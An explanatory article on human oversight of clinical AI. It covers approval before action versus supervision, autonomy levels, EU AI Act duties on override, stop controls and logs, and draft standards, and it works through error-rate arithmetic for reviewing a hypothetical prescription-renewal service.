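# Human oversight of medical AI: approval before action, supervision, override records and emergency shutdown

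## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean in medicine

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to propose steps in a patient's care, and some of these systems now carry out the steps too. Human oversight means that people check, correct or stop such a system. It has two main forms, and prescription renewal shows the difference between them.

A hypothetical clinic uses software to handle prescription renewals. A patient who takes a daily blood-pressure tablet is about to run out and asks for more. The software checks the patient's latest blood-pressure reading and kidney test and finds no reason to refuse the renewal.

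When a doctor is in the loop, the software drafts a prescription renewal, and the pharmacy receives it only after the doctor has reviewed that patient's case and approved it. If the doctor goes home early, the patient waits. When a doctor is on the loop, the software sends renewals to the pharmacy itself and keeps sending them after the doctor goes home. The doctor watches a running list of what has gone out, looks into anything odd, and can cancel a renewal or switch the service off.

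The doctor with the queue is a human in the loop, because the AI's proposal takes no effect until a person approves that case. The doctor with the running list is a human on the loop, because the AI acts without case-by-case approval while people monitor it and can correct or stop it. "Approval before action" and "supervision" are plainer names for these. "Human in command" means the authority to decide whether, where and how to use an AI system. At the invented clinic, that authority might lie with the committee that bought the service, restricted it to certain drugs and could end the contract.

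Utah already has a programme that lets AI refill prescriptions (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, 2026). In November 2026 the state's AI office posted draft legislation that sorts clinical AI largely by whether it acts before a clinician's review (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026).

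### Where the terms came from

Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest in *Let Me Take Over* (2021) that the "loop" may come from control theory, where it means a continuous cycle in which a system measures its state and adjusts itself towards a target, as a thermostat does with room temperature. A person in such a loop takes part in every cycle.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three ways the phrase has developed since then. In aviation, the person in the loop is there to prevent harm; in weapons policy, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to supply feedback or labels from which a model learns. The machine-learning sense still causes confusion in medicine. A company that says it built its X-ray software with a human in the loop may mean only that radiologists labelled the training images, so a hospital cannot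 tell from that claim who will check the results.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that the more an automated system does, the more its operator's skill and awareness fade, leaving the operator least ready to step in when it matters most. She called this an irony of automation.

Debates about weapons sharpened the distinction between "in" and "on" the loop. The US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) foresaw drones that could decide whether to attack. Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) reported that people would monitor the execution of those decisions and keep the authority to override it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gave definitions close to the medical ones. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, whereas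 an on-the-loop weapon does both under an operator who can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. Usage already varied, and Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that a US Department of Defense directive used "semi-autonomous" where many others used "in the loop".

The terms entered European AI policy on 8 April 2019, when an expert group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines name human in the loop, on the loop and in command as ways to achieve proper oversight. They define "in the loop" loosely, as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and the online text *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats this definition. Because a person can have this capability without ever using it, a doctor who could cancel any renewal but need not look at any of them might count as in the loop.

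Medical bodies tend to use the terms more strictly. The American Medical Informatics Association's diagram *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible* reserves "in the loop" for approval before action. But usage still varies. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, describes an AI agent that prepares packages of work for a clinician to review and calls this "human-on-the-loop supervision", although most others would call review before use "in the loop". Anyone who reads either phrase in a product description would benefit from asking what the system does when nobody responds.

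### A gate and a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish "in the loop" from "on the loop" by what a person's contribution causes, rather than by the spatial image the terms suggest. Someone is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective result without them. Someone is on the loop if the process produces its results by default and that person can prevent, change or override those results from outside. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

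This settles some cases that look alike. Suppose the invented service shows the doctor each renewal at noon and sends it at five o'clock unless the doctor objects. The screen might be identical to that of an approval queue, with the same patient details and the same two buttons. But if the doctor does nothing, the renewal is sent, whereas an approval queue would hold it. Baum and Laux find the same pair on an older engineering scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if a human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. On that scale the difference is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux consider it a difference in kind, because an approval requirement is a gate and a veto window is a switch.

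Whether someone is in or on the loop also depends on the decision, so it makes little sense to say that a product as a whole "has a human in the loop". The doctor at the invented clinic might be in the loop for dose changes, approving each one, but on the loop for renewals at the old dose, merely supervising them. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose a similar division, in which an algorithm acts alone on a subset of patients and supports clinicians with the rest.

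Supervision also varies in timing. Baum and Laux call it synchronous when a person can step in before a result takes effect, and asynchronous when the person reviews logs or samples later and corrects the system's future behaviour. They add an anticipatory form, in which people set limits beforehand and revise them based on what the system does. A list of drugs that the service may renew would be one such limit. Poursoltan and colleagues use "on the loop" only for review after the AI has acted. They also ask whether reviewers find errors while there is still time to correct them. This matters in medicine because a late review can sometimes protect the patient as well as improve the system. For example, a doctor who spots a wrong renewal the next morning may still reach the patient before they take the first tablet.

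The most contentious part of the paper is about routine approval. Baum and Laux define being in the loop purely in terms of cause and effect. Oversight requires a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. A doctor who clicks "approve" on every renewal without judging any of them is a necessary step in the process but oversees nothing. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, where they write that a gate people pass routinely supplies "no oversight at all". Effective supervision may therefore protect patients better than perfunctory approval, even though approval sounds like the tighter control.

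Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight is always an on-the-loop role, and they read EU law the same way. This is harder to accept as a description of ordinary practice, because a pharmacist who examines each proposed renewal and rejects the bad ones is surely overseeing the software. They reply that one person can both run the process and oversee it, but that combining the roles brings conflicts of interest and a loss of critical distance. The argument is conceptual and leaves open how often approval in real clinics becomes routine, but a clinician's signature on every case does not by itself show that anyone was checking.

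### Five levels of clinical autonomy

The two arrangements leave out many cases, including software that only advises. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) offers a finer scale with five levels, A0 to A4. Each level applies to a particular task and action within a hospital's workflow, so the same software can have different levels in different places. The hypothetical renewal service could operate at any of the five.

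| Level | The invented service at this level | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A0, informational support | It displays the patient's recent readings and current drugs. | The clinician decides and acts |
| A1, advisory decision support | It recommends a renewal, which the doctor then writes. | The clinician decides and acts |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | It prepares a renewal and sends it once the doctor approves that case. | Human in the loop |
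| A3, bounded delegated action | It sends renewals itself, within limits that the clinic has set. | Human on the loop, if someone supervises |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | It manages the patient's treatment over months and adapts its plan as readings come in. | Human on the loop, if someone supervises |

Moving from A1 to A2 lets the software prepare something that a computer can execute, but it still needs what Liu and Liu call explicit, informed, case-specific authorisation. That requirement ends at A3. Liu and Liu call the step from A2 to A3 the delegation boundary, and it separates approval before action from supervision. Up to A2, a clinician has to make each action happen, whereas from A3 on actions happen by default and people can only watch, correct and stop them. If nobody is watching, a system at A3 or A4 is out of the loop, even if the hospital's policy calls it something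 else.

Other writers put the important step in much the same place. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey from October 2026, treats drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, from June 2026, places its critical transition between advice and delegated execution. These are all still proposals, and Liu and Liu themselves ask for independent tests of whether different people would give the same system the same grade.

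Their test requires an informed decision, so it excludes a case that the gate-and-switch account allows. Suppose a doctor releases fifty renewals with one click and opens none of them. The click is necessary, so the doctor is in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, but it is hardly an informed decision about each patient, and the software has in effect authorized the renewals.

Four familiar kinds of system show how the test works, although their makers and users might argue over the details.

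A sepsis alert warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert is at level A1 if a clinician decides what to do. The level changes if the hospital sets the alert to trigger an action automatically. Poursoltan and colleagues describe workflows in which a prediction by itself starts outreach or triage under a protocol, and clinical staff review flagged or sampled cases afterwards. These workflows would be at A3.

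An AI-drafted reply to a patient's message is at A2. The AI writes the full reply, but a clinician must read, edit and send it. A system that talks to patients directly and passes selected conversations to staff for later review is at A3.

Autonomous eye screening checks people with diabetes for retinal damage. A technician photographs the eye, and the software reports whether the patient needs to see a specialist. No clinician reads the image first. This is A3 for a narrow task, because the software has delegated authority over the screening result but not over treatment.

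An automated insulin pump is part of a loop in the control engineers' sense. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes and the pump adjusts the flow of insulin towards a target, within set limits. No one could approve each adjustment, so the pump is at A3 for this background dosing. With many pumps, the wearer still has to confirm the larger dose at mealtimes, which is closer to A2. The person on the loop is usually the patient or a parent, and the clinic reviews the data from time to time.

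### Overriding and stopping

Whichever arrangement a clinic chooses, a few more terms describe what happens when the AI is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It threatens approval most directly because the reviewer sees the AI's answer before acting. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to them.

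An override is a person's rejection, change or reversal of what the AI proposed or did in a particular case. A doctor in the loop who declines a draft renewal overrides it before it can do harm. A doctor on the loop may have to recall a prescription that has already reached the pharmacy, which is possible only if there is still time. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, argue that when AI manages care over weeks or months, an override that exists in name gives no effective control once timely correction is no longer feasible.

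An emergency stop, or deactivation, is a control or procedure that immediately halts all or part of an AI system, whereas an override applies to one patient.

A halted system is in a safe state if patients are at least as well protected as they would be under ordinary care without it. Switching the software off does not guarantee this. If the hypothetical service stops at noon with forty requests in a queue that no one knows about, some patients will run out of tablets. Before the clinic had the service, a receptionist would have taken those calls. Liu and Liu would keep certain functions running when an AI loses its authority to act, including monitoring, tracking of unfinished obligations and a separate way to raise the alarm. At the clinic, staff would then have a list of the forty patients and could start phoning them.

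## What the law and the draft standards require

The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) will in most cases require companies that sell AI for patient care to supply a way to override it and a way to stop it. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules on human oversight will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The standards that should fill in the detail are still drafts. The most practical advice so far comes from a Spanish agency, whose guides are not binding. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a comparable general rule.

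The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the invented renewal service example, the software company is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. A hospital that builds a tool for its own wards and runs it under its own name has both sets of duties.

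Most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under the usual route for medical AI, a system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess the device. MDCG 2025-6, a June 2025 question-and-answer document from national device authorities and the EU's AI board, gives non-binding guidance on the overlap between the Act and device law. Under that guidance, the lowest-risk devices, which manufacturers assess themselves, generally fall outside the high-risk class. Software that informs treatment decisions normally needs an outside assessment, so the renewal service would probably be high-risk, while a program that only books appointments would not. Emergency triage systems are high-risk by a separate route, the list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III.

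### Overriding and stopping under Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, places its duties on the provider. The text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Paragraph 3 lets the provider build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the provider must decide on the measures before the product goes on sale. A provider that merely tells a clinic to "ensure appropriate human review" has arguably not identified a measure.

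Under paragraph 4, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Under point (d), they must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Under point (e), they must be able to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

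Under point (d), a doctor at the hypothetical clinic might disregard a draft renewal, override it by changing the dose, or reverse it by recalling a prescription that has already gone to the pharmacy. Reversal is the hardest of the three to provide, because the software company may not control how fast the pharmacy acts on a cancellation.

Overseers must have these powers "as appropriate and proportionate", and point (e) offers a choice between intervening and interrupting, so a provider could perhaps argue that a low-stakes product needs only a way to correct it while it runs. The Act also doesn't define "safe state", so the makers of an insulin pump and of a renewal service must each decide what a safe halt means for their own patients.

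Article 14 does not require approval before action for medical AI, and a system that acts under supervision can comply. Paragraph 5 requires at least two people to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The article does not use the phrases "in the loop" or "on the loop", but its wording largely supports Baum and Laux's view that oversight is always an on-the-loop role. However, a provider could also meet Article 14 with an approval queue.

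### Logs, and whether they have to show overrides

The provider must also make a high-risk system technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires the logs to capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to monitoring by the provider after sale, and to monitoring by the deployer in use.

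Article 12 does not mention overrides or explicitly require a system to record that a doctor rejected its proposal, what the doctor did instead, or why.

There is a decent argument that the logging requirement covers overrides anyway. A run of rejected renewals is one of the clearest signs that something has gone wrong, so recording overrides helps identify risk. A clinic can also hardly monitor a system's operation without knowing how often its staff correct it. But this is an inference from the stated purposes, and a provider that logged only inputs, outputs and error codes could defend its choice.

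Article 12 of the Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database that the system searched, the input data that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act does not expressly require a log of who checked the output of a system that prescribes drugs.

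The provider and the deployer must each keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's in nearly the same words. If the renewal service runs on the company's servers, the clinic may have no logs under its control, and it would need a contract that lets it see them.

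Six months can be a short time to keep logs in medicine. If the invented service renewed a drug in January that was slowly damaging a patient's kidneys, a blood test might not reveal the damage until September. A company that deleted its logs in July would have met the six-month minimum, although the clinic could argue that six months was never appropriate for a prescribing system. The law on patient records often requires much longer retention, but a log file on a vendor's server is not necessarily part of the patient's record. Conversely, Articles 19 and 26 do not cover a reason that a doctor types into the patient's notes, because it is not an automatically generated log.

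### What the hospital owes

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, such as hospitals. A hospital must use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor its operation. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A doctor who can see a dangerous pattern in the outgoing renewals, but has to wait for next week's committee before switching anything off, arguably lacks the necessary authority. The hospital remains free to organise its own staff and resources. If it controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace.

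Paragraph 5 comes closest to a duty to stop the system. If a deployer has reason to consider that the system could present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. In EU product law, "risk" means the potential to harm health or safety beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. Since "reason to consider" is enough, a hospital should not wait for an injury before acting. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

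The provider must therefore supply a way to stop the system, and the deployer is responsible for deciding to stop it. If a clinic's stop button fails, the clinic must still suspend use, if necessary by cutting the system's connection to the pharmacy.

### When these duties start, and what could change them

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, pushed back the AI Act's dates. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. Lawmakers said they made the change because the standards and the national bodies that were to assess products were both late.

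| Date | What happens | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's duty to support staff's AI literacy began to apply | Providers and deployers |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation entered into force | – |
| 1 August 2027 | Guidelines on fitting the Act together with product law are due | European Commission |
| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts limiting overlapping duties are due | European Commission |
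| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in medical devices | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply | Providers and deployers |

Only the AI literacy duty is already in force. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of the people who operate their systems. Under the 2026 amendment, they need not guarantee any particular person's level of literacy. The duty is soft, but a hospital that leaves its reviewers untrained until 2028 would struggle to show that it had complied.

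The European Union's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market on 2 August 2028 only if its design changes significantly from that date. This exemption also covers later copies. Once one unit has lawfully gone on sale or into service, the provider can keep selling the same type and model unchanged. A renewal service launched in July 2028 could therefore reach new clinics years later without an Article 14 stop control. Deployers are exempt too, so those clinics would not have the Article 26 duties either. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, and a public hospital would need legal advice on whether it counts as one. The exemption may be less useful for software than it seems, because one significant design change ends it.

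The duties could also shrink where they overlap with device law, which AI in a medical device must satisfy too. The amendment tells the Commission to address this overlap by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member states) objects. These acts can limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 if product law gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission could therefore reduce a provider's duties on oversight and logs, which are in Articles 12, 14 and 19. It could not use this power to relieve a hospital of its duty to assign competent overseers or to suspend a risky system, because those duties are in Article 26.

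In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed a revision of the medical-device regulations, COM(2025) 1023, which would move them from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. For Section B products, the high-risk requirements do not apply directly and have to be incorporated into the sector's own law. The July 2026 regulation made this move for machinery but left medical devices in Section A. The device revision was still a proposal at that point, and it has no legal effect until Parliament and the Council adopt it.

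The Commission has to write the AI Act's design requirements, including Articles 12 and 14, into machinery law, along with Article 19 and three articles on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. It does not have to include Article 26. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, manufacturers would still have to build the stop control, but the AI Act would no longer oblige hospitals to staff the oversight or suspend use. Any such duty would have to come from other law. Until lawmakers make that change, a hospital can reasonably plan for 2 August 2028.

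### Spain's guidance

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), published a guide to human oversight that gives more practical detail than the Act. The guide, dated 10 December 2025, came out of a pilot in which companies and authorities tried out the new rules together. It is not legally binding. AESIA offers it as help until harmonised standards exist, and planned to update it once the Digital Omnibus became law.

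AESIA wants every high-risk system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whether people approve each action or supervise the system. This is firmer than Article 14, which allows a "similar procedure" and takes proportionality into account. Article 14 also specifies a halt in a safe state, while AESIA calls for an immediate one, and the two can conflict when a patient depends on the machine from minute to minute. AESIA also mentions a business continuity plan so that the work the system supported can recover.

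The second rule is that the system should record, in every case, both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally carried out. This covers much of what Article 12 does not specify. If the hypothetical service proposed a renewal at 10 mg and the doctor issued 5 mg, the record would include both doses but not the doctor's reason for the change.

AESIA's companion guide on records, also non-binding and of the same date, only partly reflects this. AESIA (2025) lists the fields that logs often contain, including the time of each action, the user's identity, the model version, the inputs, the outputs and any alerts. The list has no separate field for the person's final action or the reason for it. Two worked examples come closer, as one on insulin delivery includes changes to the dose that the doctor prescribed, and one on staff promotions includes the justification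 for each decision. A hospital that copied only the general list could record just half of the pair that the oversight guide calls for.

According to AESIA, the deployer chooses between approval and supervision for its own use of the system, and documents that choice and the accompanying procedure. The provider supplies the technical means for either, and explains in its manuals how to interrupt the system. AESIA usually recommends approval before action for high-risk uses, and in its insulin-pump example a doctor validates each proposed dose. It is unenthusiastic about supervision, which it understands narrowly as intervention after the event. It also suggests a test mode that produces deliberate errors to check whether reviewers notice them. Hospitals can depart from any of this without breaking the law, but a Spanish hospital might want to record its reasons for doing so.

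### The draft standards

Standards are voluntary, but when the EU cites one in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. This gives providers a strong reason to follow the standard. The EU has not yet cited the draft standards on logging and human oversight, so a company that advertises compliance with them is following drafts that may still change.

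The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, is *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Its enquiry, the stage at which national members comment, began on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027. The draft's cover carries a warning that it is not a European Standard. AESIA's guides of December 2025 list Part 1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but its title has since narrowed to logging, and human oversight now has its own part.

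For the purposes of Article 12, CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This tests the product, so a hospital could still learn little from a compliant log about whether its doctors had been correcting the product's mistakes.

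The draft defines an event broadly, as any kind of change or an expected change that does not occur. The latter could cover a doctor's failure to answer an alert. CEN's examples are more technical: sensor readings, accuracy, use of computing resources, security status and data quality. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, says the draft also covers changes in external factors such as users. The chapter on remote biometric identification is the only one with a heading that refers to the people who review results. Article 12 likewise mentions these people only for remote biometric identification.

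CEN is stricter than the Act about how long logs must be kept. The provider must assess the hazardous situations its system could create. If any of them could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. Under this rule, the company in the kidney example could not have deleted its logs in July.

The draft standard prEN 18229-3 covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. The contents list online follows Article 14 closely, with separate clauses on functions to disregard, override and reverse an output and on the transition to a safe state. Other clauses cover testing for automation bias, overload of the people overseeing the system, and the reaction timeframe, which is presumably how long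 a person has to intervene. Another covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as with an automated insulin pump.

The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring, all of which sound like supervision. Only one heading suggests a mandatory approval step, and it concerns identification outputs in biometric systems. Headings are weak evidence, and the final text may differ, but a hospital that prefers approval before action should be prepared to design that step itself.

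The third draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), numbered 24970, is international. It was out for a vote from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026 and had reached the final-draft stage by early June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). ISO/IEC describes it as common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk-management system. Neither its title nor its abstract mentions overrides. The European logging draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970, whose European edition is planned for 14 June 2027. Another international draft, DIN's *Information technology* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 42105, will offer guidance on human oversight of AI systems in general.

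### The United States and the United Kingdom

In American law, the clinician's judgement matters earlier, in deciding whether software is a medical device at all. A 2016 amendment to federal law exempts decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, it lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in its nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. In the revision, the FDA became more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

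The invented renewal service may fall outside device regulation if it recommends a renewal and shows the doctor the readings and the reasoning. If it sends the prescription itself, no professional reviews the decision first, and the company could not rely on the exemption. American law therefore favors designs that let the clinician check the recommendation, but the exemption does not depend on whether the clinician does so.

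No federal rule requires a stop control or an override log for medical AI in general. The FDA can impose specific controls on particular types of device, as it has for automated insulin dosing. The closest equivalent to an override log is a requirement for certified health-record software, and certification is voluntary for developers. Under a federal rule published in January 2024, certified software had to let clinicians give feedback on rule-based decision support and make that feedback exportable, along with the action taken, the user and the date. The requirement did not cover predictive AI. States may act before the federal government does, as Utah's draft legislation on clinical AI suggests.

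The United Kingdom has no AI act. AI that counts as a medical device comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which contain no general requirement for a stop control or override log. In England, two NHS clinical safety standards divide responsibilities much as the EU does between provider and deployer. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that put it into use. Each group must identify hazards, record them in a hazard log and control them. Neither standard prescribes a stop button, but a hospital that listed "the service keeps sending wrong renewals overnight" as a hazard would have to write down how it planned to stop them.

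## Deciding which actions need approval beforehand

For most medical AI, neither European nor American law settles whether a clinician must approve an action before it takes effect. The hospital or clinic therefore has to decide, and it should decide separately for each action. The hypothetical renewal service sends renewals, but it might also change doses, refuse requests and remind patients about blood tests, and some of these actions can do far more harm than others if the service gets them wrong.

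### Five questions for each action

The work starts with a list of everything the system can do by itself. The list should include actions that look like inaction, such as refusing a request or leaving someone off a recall list, since staff may never hear about those. For each action, the clinic then asks:

- How severe is a plausible error, and can anyone reverse it?
- How soon does harm follow, compared with the time staff would need to notice the error and undo it?
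- How many cases arrive in a day, and how long does that leave for each?
- Could a reviewer see the error from the information on the screen?
- What does it cost the patient to wait for approval?

The best reason to require approval beforehand is that an action could quickly cause severe, irreversible harm. Approval is less suitable when reviewers have so many requests that they start skimming, or when it would cause a harmful delay. It's also easy to overlook whether reviewers can see enough to catch a mistake. If the software misreads a scanned hospital letter and the doctor sees only the software's summary, the doctor can keep approving prescription renewals without noticing the error. The clinic would have to show the doctor the letter itself, because another signature based on the same summary wouldn't help.

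Here is how the answers might come out at the invented clinic.

| Action | Plausible error | Time before harm | Can a reviewer see it? | Cost of waiting | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remind a patient about a blood test | Needless trip | None to speak of | Yes | Low | Supervision |
| Renew a blood-pressure tablet at the old dose | Tablet no longer suits the patient's kidneys | Days to weeks | Yes, with the test results on screen | Patient may run out | Supervision, with approval for risky cases |
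| Change a dose | Dose too high or too low | Hours to weeks | Usually | Low if the old dose is safe meanwhile | Approval |
| Renew methotrexate, an arthritis drug taken weekly | Label says "daily", which can kill | Days | Yes | Low if the patient asks early | Approval |
| Refuse a renewal | Patient goes without a drug they need | Days, sometimes less | Only if someone looks at refusals | Almost none | Approval |

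Refusals also warrant a doctor's approval, even though they may look cautious enough to leave to the software. Waiting for approval leaves a patient hardly worse off than an immediate refusal would, and without it a wrong refusal could go unnoticed until the patient's tablets run out.

A risk matrix is a more compact way to choose. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) score a system on how much its output influences a decision and on the consequence of a wrong decision. The consequence combines the severity of the harm, its probability, and the chance of detecting the error before harm occurs. Systems with low scores are supervised, and those with medium scores need approval before action. Those with the highest scores may only advise, and a person decides. They call this "human in command", a narrower use of the phrase than usual. Automated appointment scheduling,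 for example, has medium influence and low consequence, so it is suitable for supervision.

A hospital with two hundred AI products may well need something this quick. But the matrix doesn't include how quickly a system must act. Kandikatla and Radeljić accept that human review causes delay and could hinder emergency care, yet they would have a person confirm or control an autonomous car's collision avoidance, and the car may crash while it waits for confirmation. Scoring detectability also causes a subtler problem, because errors that are hard to detect raise the risk score and make the system more likely to need prior approval, but reviewers are least likely to catch those errors.

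The clinic should record its choice for each action. Liu and Liu propose an "automation scope of practice", which records what the system may do and under what conditions, and a safety case that links this authority to evidence from the place where the system runs. If a condition fails, the clinic withholds, downgrades or suspends the action. For example, the invented service might be allowed to renew blood-pressure tablets by itself only while it can read laboratory results. If the laboratory connection fails, a doctor must approve renewals again. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional, so a clinic that is satisfied with approval can keep it.

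### When approval reduces errors

Approval sounds as though it could only help, but reviewers sometimes change proposals that were right. Whether they do more good than harm depends on three rates:

- e, the AI's error rate, is the share of its proposals that are wrong.
- c, the catch rate, is the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer detects and corrects.
- f, the false-change rate, is the share of correct proposals that a reviewer wrongly changes.

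Under approval, a final action can be wrong because the AI erred and the reviewer missed it, which happens in e(1 − c) of all cases. It can also be wrong because the AI was right and the reviewer spoiled it, which happens in (1 − e)f. The share of wrong final actions is therefore:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the share is simply e. Approval reduces errors only if its total is smaller than e, and rearranging gives:

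ec > (1 − e)f

Prior approval reduces errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Because a decent AI makes far more correct proposals than wrong ones, reviewers who wrongly change a small share of the correct ones can cancel out the benefit of catching a large share of the wrong ones.

Suppose the invented service handles 1,000 renewals in a ten-hour day and gets 2% of them, or 20, wrong. Doctors who review every case before approval catch 60% of these errors, or 12, and miss 8. They also wrongly change 1% of the 980 correct renewals, or about 10. That leaves about 18 wrong actions, compared with 20 without review.

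That is a lot of work for two renewals. One doctor approving every case without breaks would have 36 seconds for each. At two minutes per case, the clinic would need more than three doctors working the full ten hours. It would also struggle to see any benefit from day to day, because the number of AI errors would typically vary by about four through chance alone.

The benefit is also fragile. With the other figures unchanged, it disappears if the catch rate falls below 49%, the false-change rate rises above about 1.2%, or the AI's error rate falls below about 1.6%. At an error rate of 1%, review by doctors with the same catch and false-change rates would increase the number of wrong renewals from 10 to 14. A clinic that introduced approval for an early version of the software should redo this calculation after an upgrade, using its own reviewers' catch and false-change rates.

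Counting every wrong action equally is a serious simplification. A doctor who orders an unnecessary blood test does less harm than a service that keeps renewing a drug for someone whose kidneys are failing. To allow for this, let M be the average harm that a caught AI error would have done, and F the average harm of a false change. Approval is then worthwhile if ecM is greater than (1 − e)fF plus the average harm per case from waiting. If waiting did no harm, requiring approval for every case would be worthwhile even at an error rate of 1%, as long as caught AI errors would have been, on average, more than about 1.65 times as harmful as doctors' false changes.

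However, waiting for approval usually does some harm. In the original example, approval prevents a net 2.2 wrong actions per 1,000 renewals. If running out of tablets is as bad as a wrong renewal, the harm from waiting cancels that benefit when the queue causes one patient in 450 to run out.

### Approving only the risky cases

Doctors may do better with fewer cases and more time. Suppose the invented service flags 100 of its 1,000 renewals as risky, and these contain 14 of the 20 errors. One doctor has six minutes for each flagged case and catches 90% of the errors among them. The doctor misses one or two errors and turns about one correct renewal into a wrong one. The other 6 errors are among the 900 unflagged renewals, which go straight to the pharmacy. This leaves about 8 wrong actions, less than half the number that remain when doctors must approve every renewal.

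The clinic could instead send the flagged renewals at once and have the doctor review them afterwards. Suppose the doctor catches the same errors, but only 80% of them in time to protect the patient. About 11 wrong actions would remain, so approval beforehand prevents two or three more a day. The clinic has to decide whether that justifies making 100 patients wait.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table gives the expected number of wrong actions per 1,000 renewals when some of the invented figures change and the rest stay the same.

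| Change | No review | Approve every case | Approve the flagged tenth | Review the flagged tenth afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.0 | 17.8 | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| The AI's error rate is 1% | 10.0 | 13.9 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| The flagged tenth contains only 10% of the errors | 20.0 | 17.8 | 19.2 | 19.5 |
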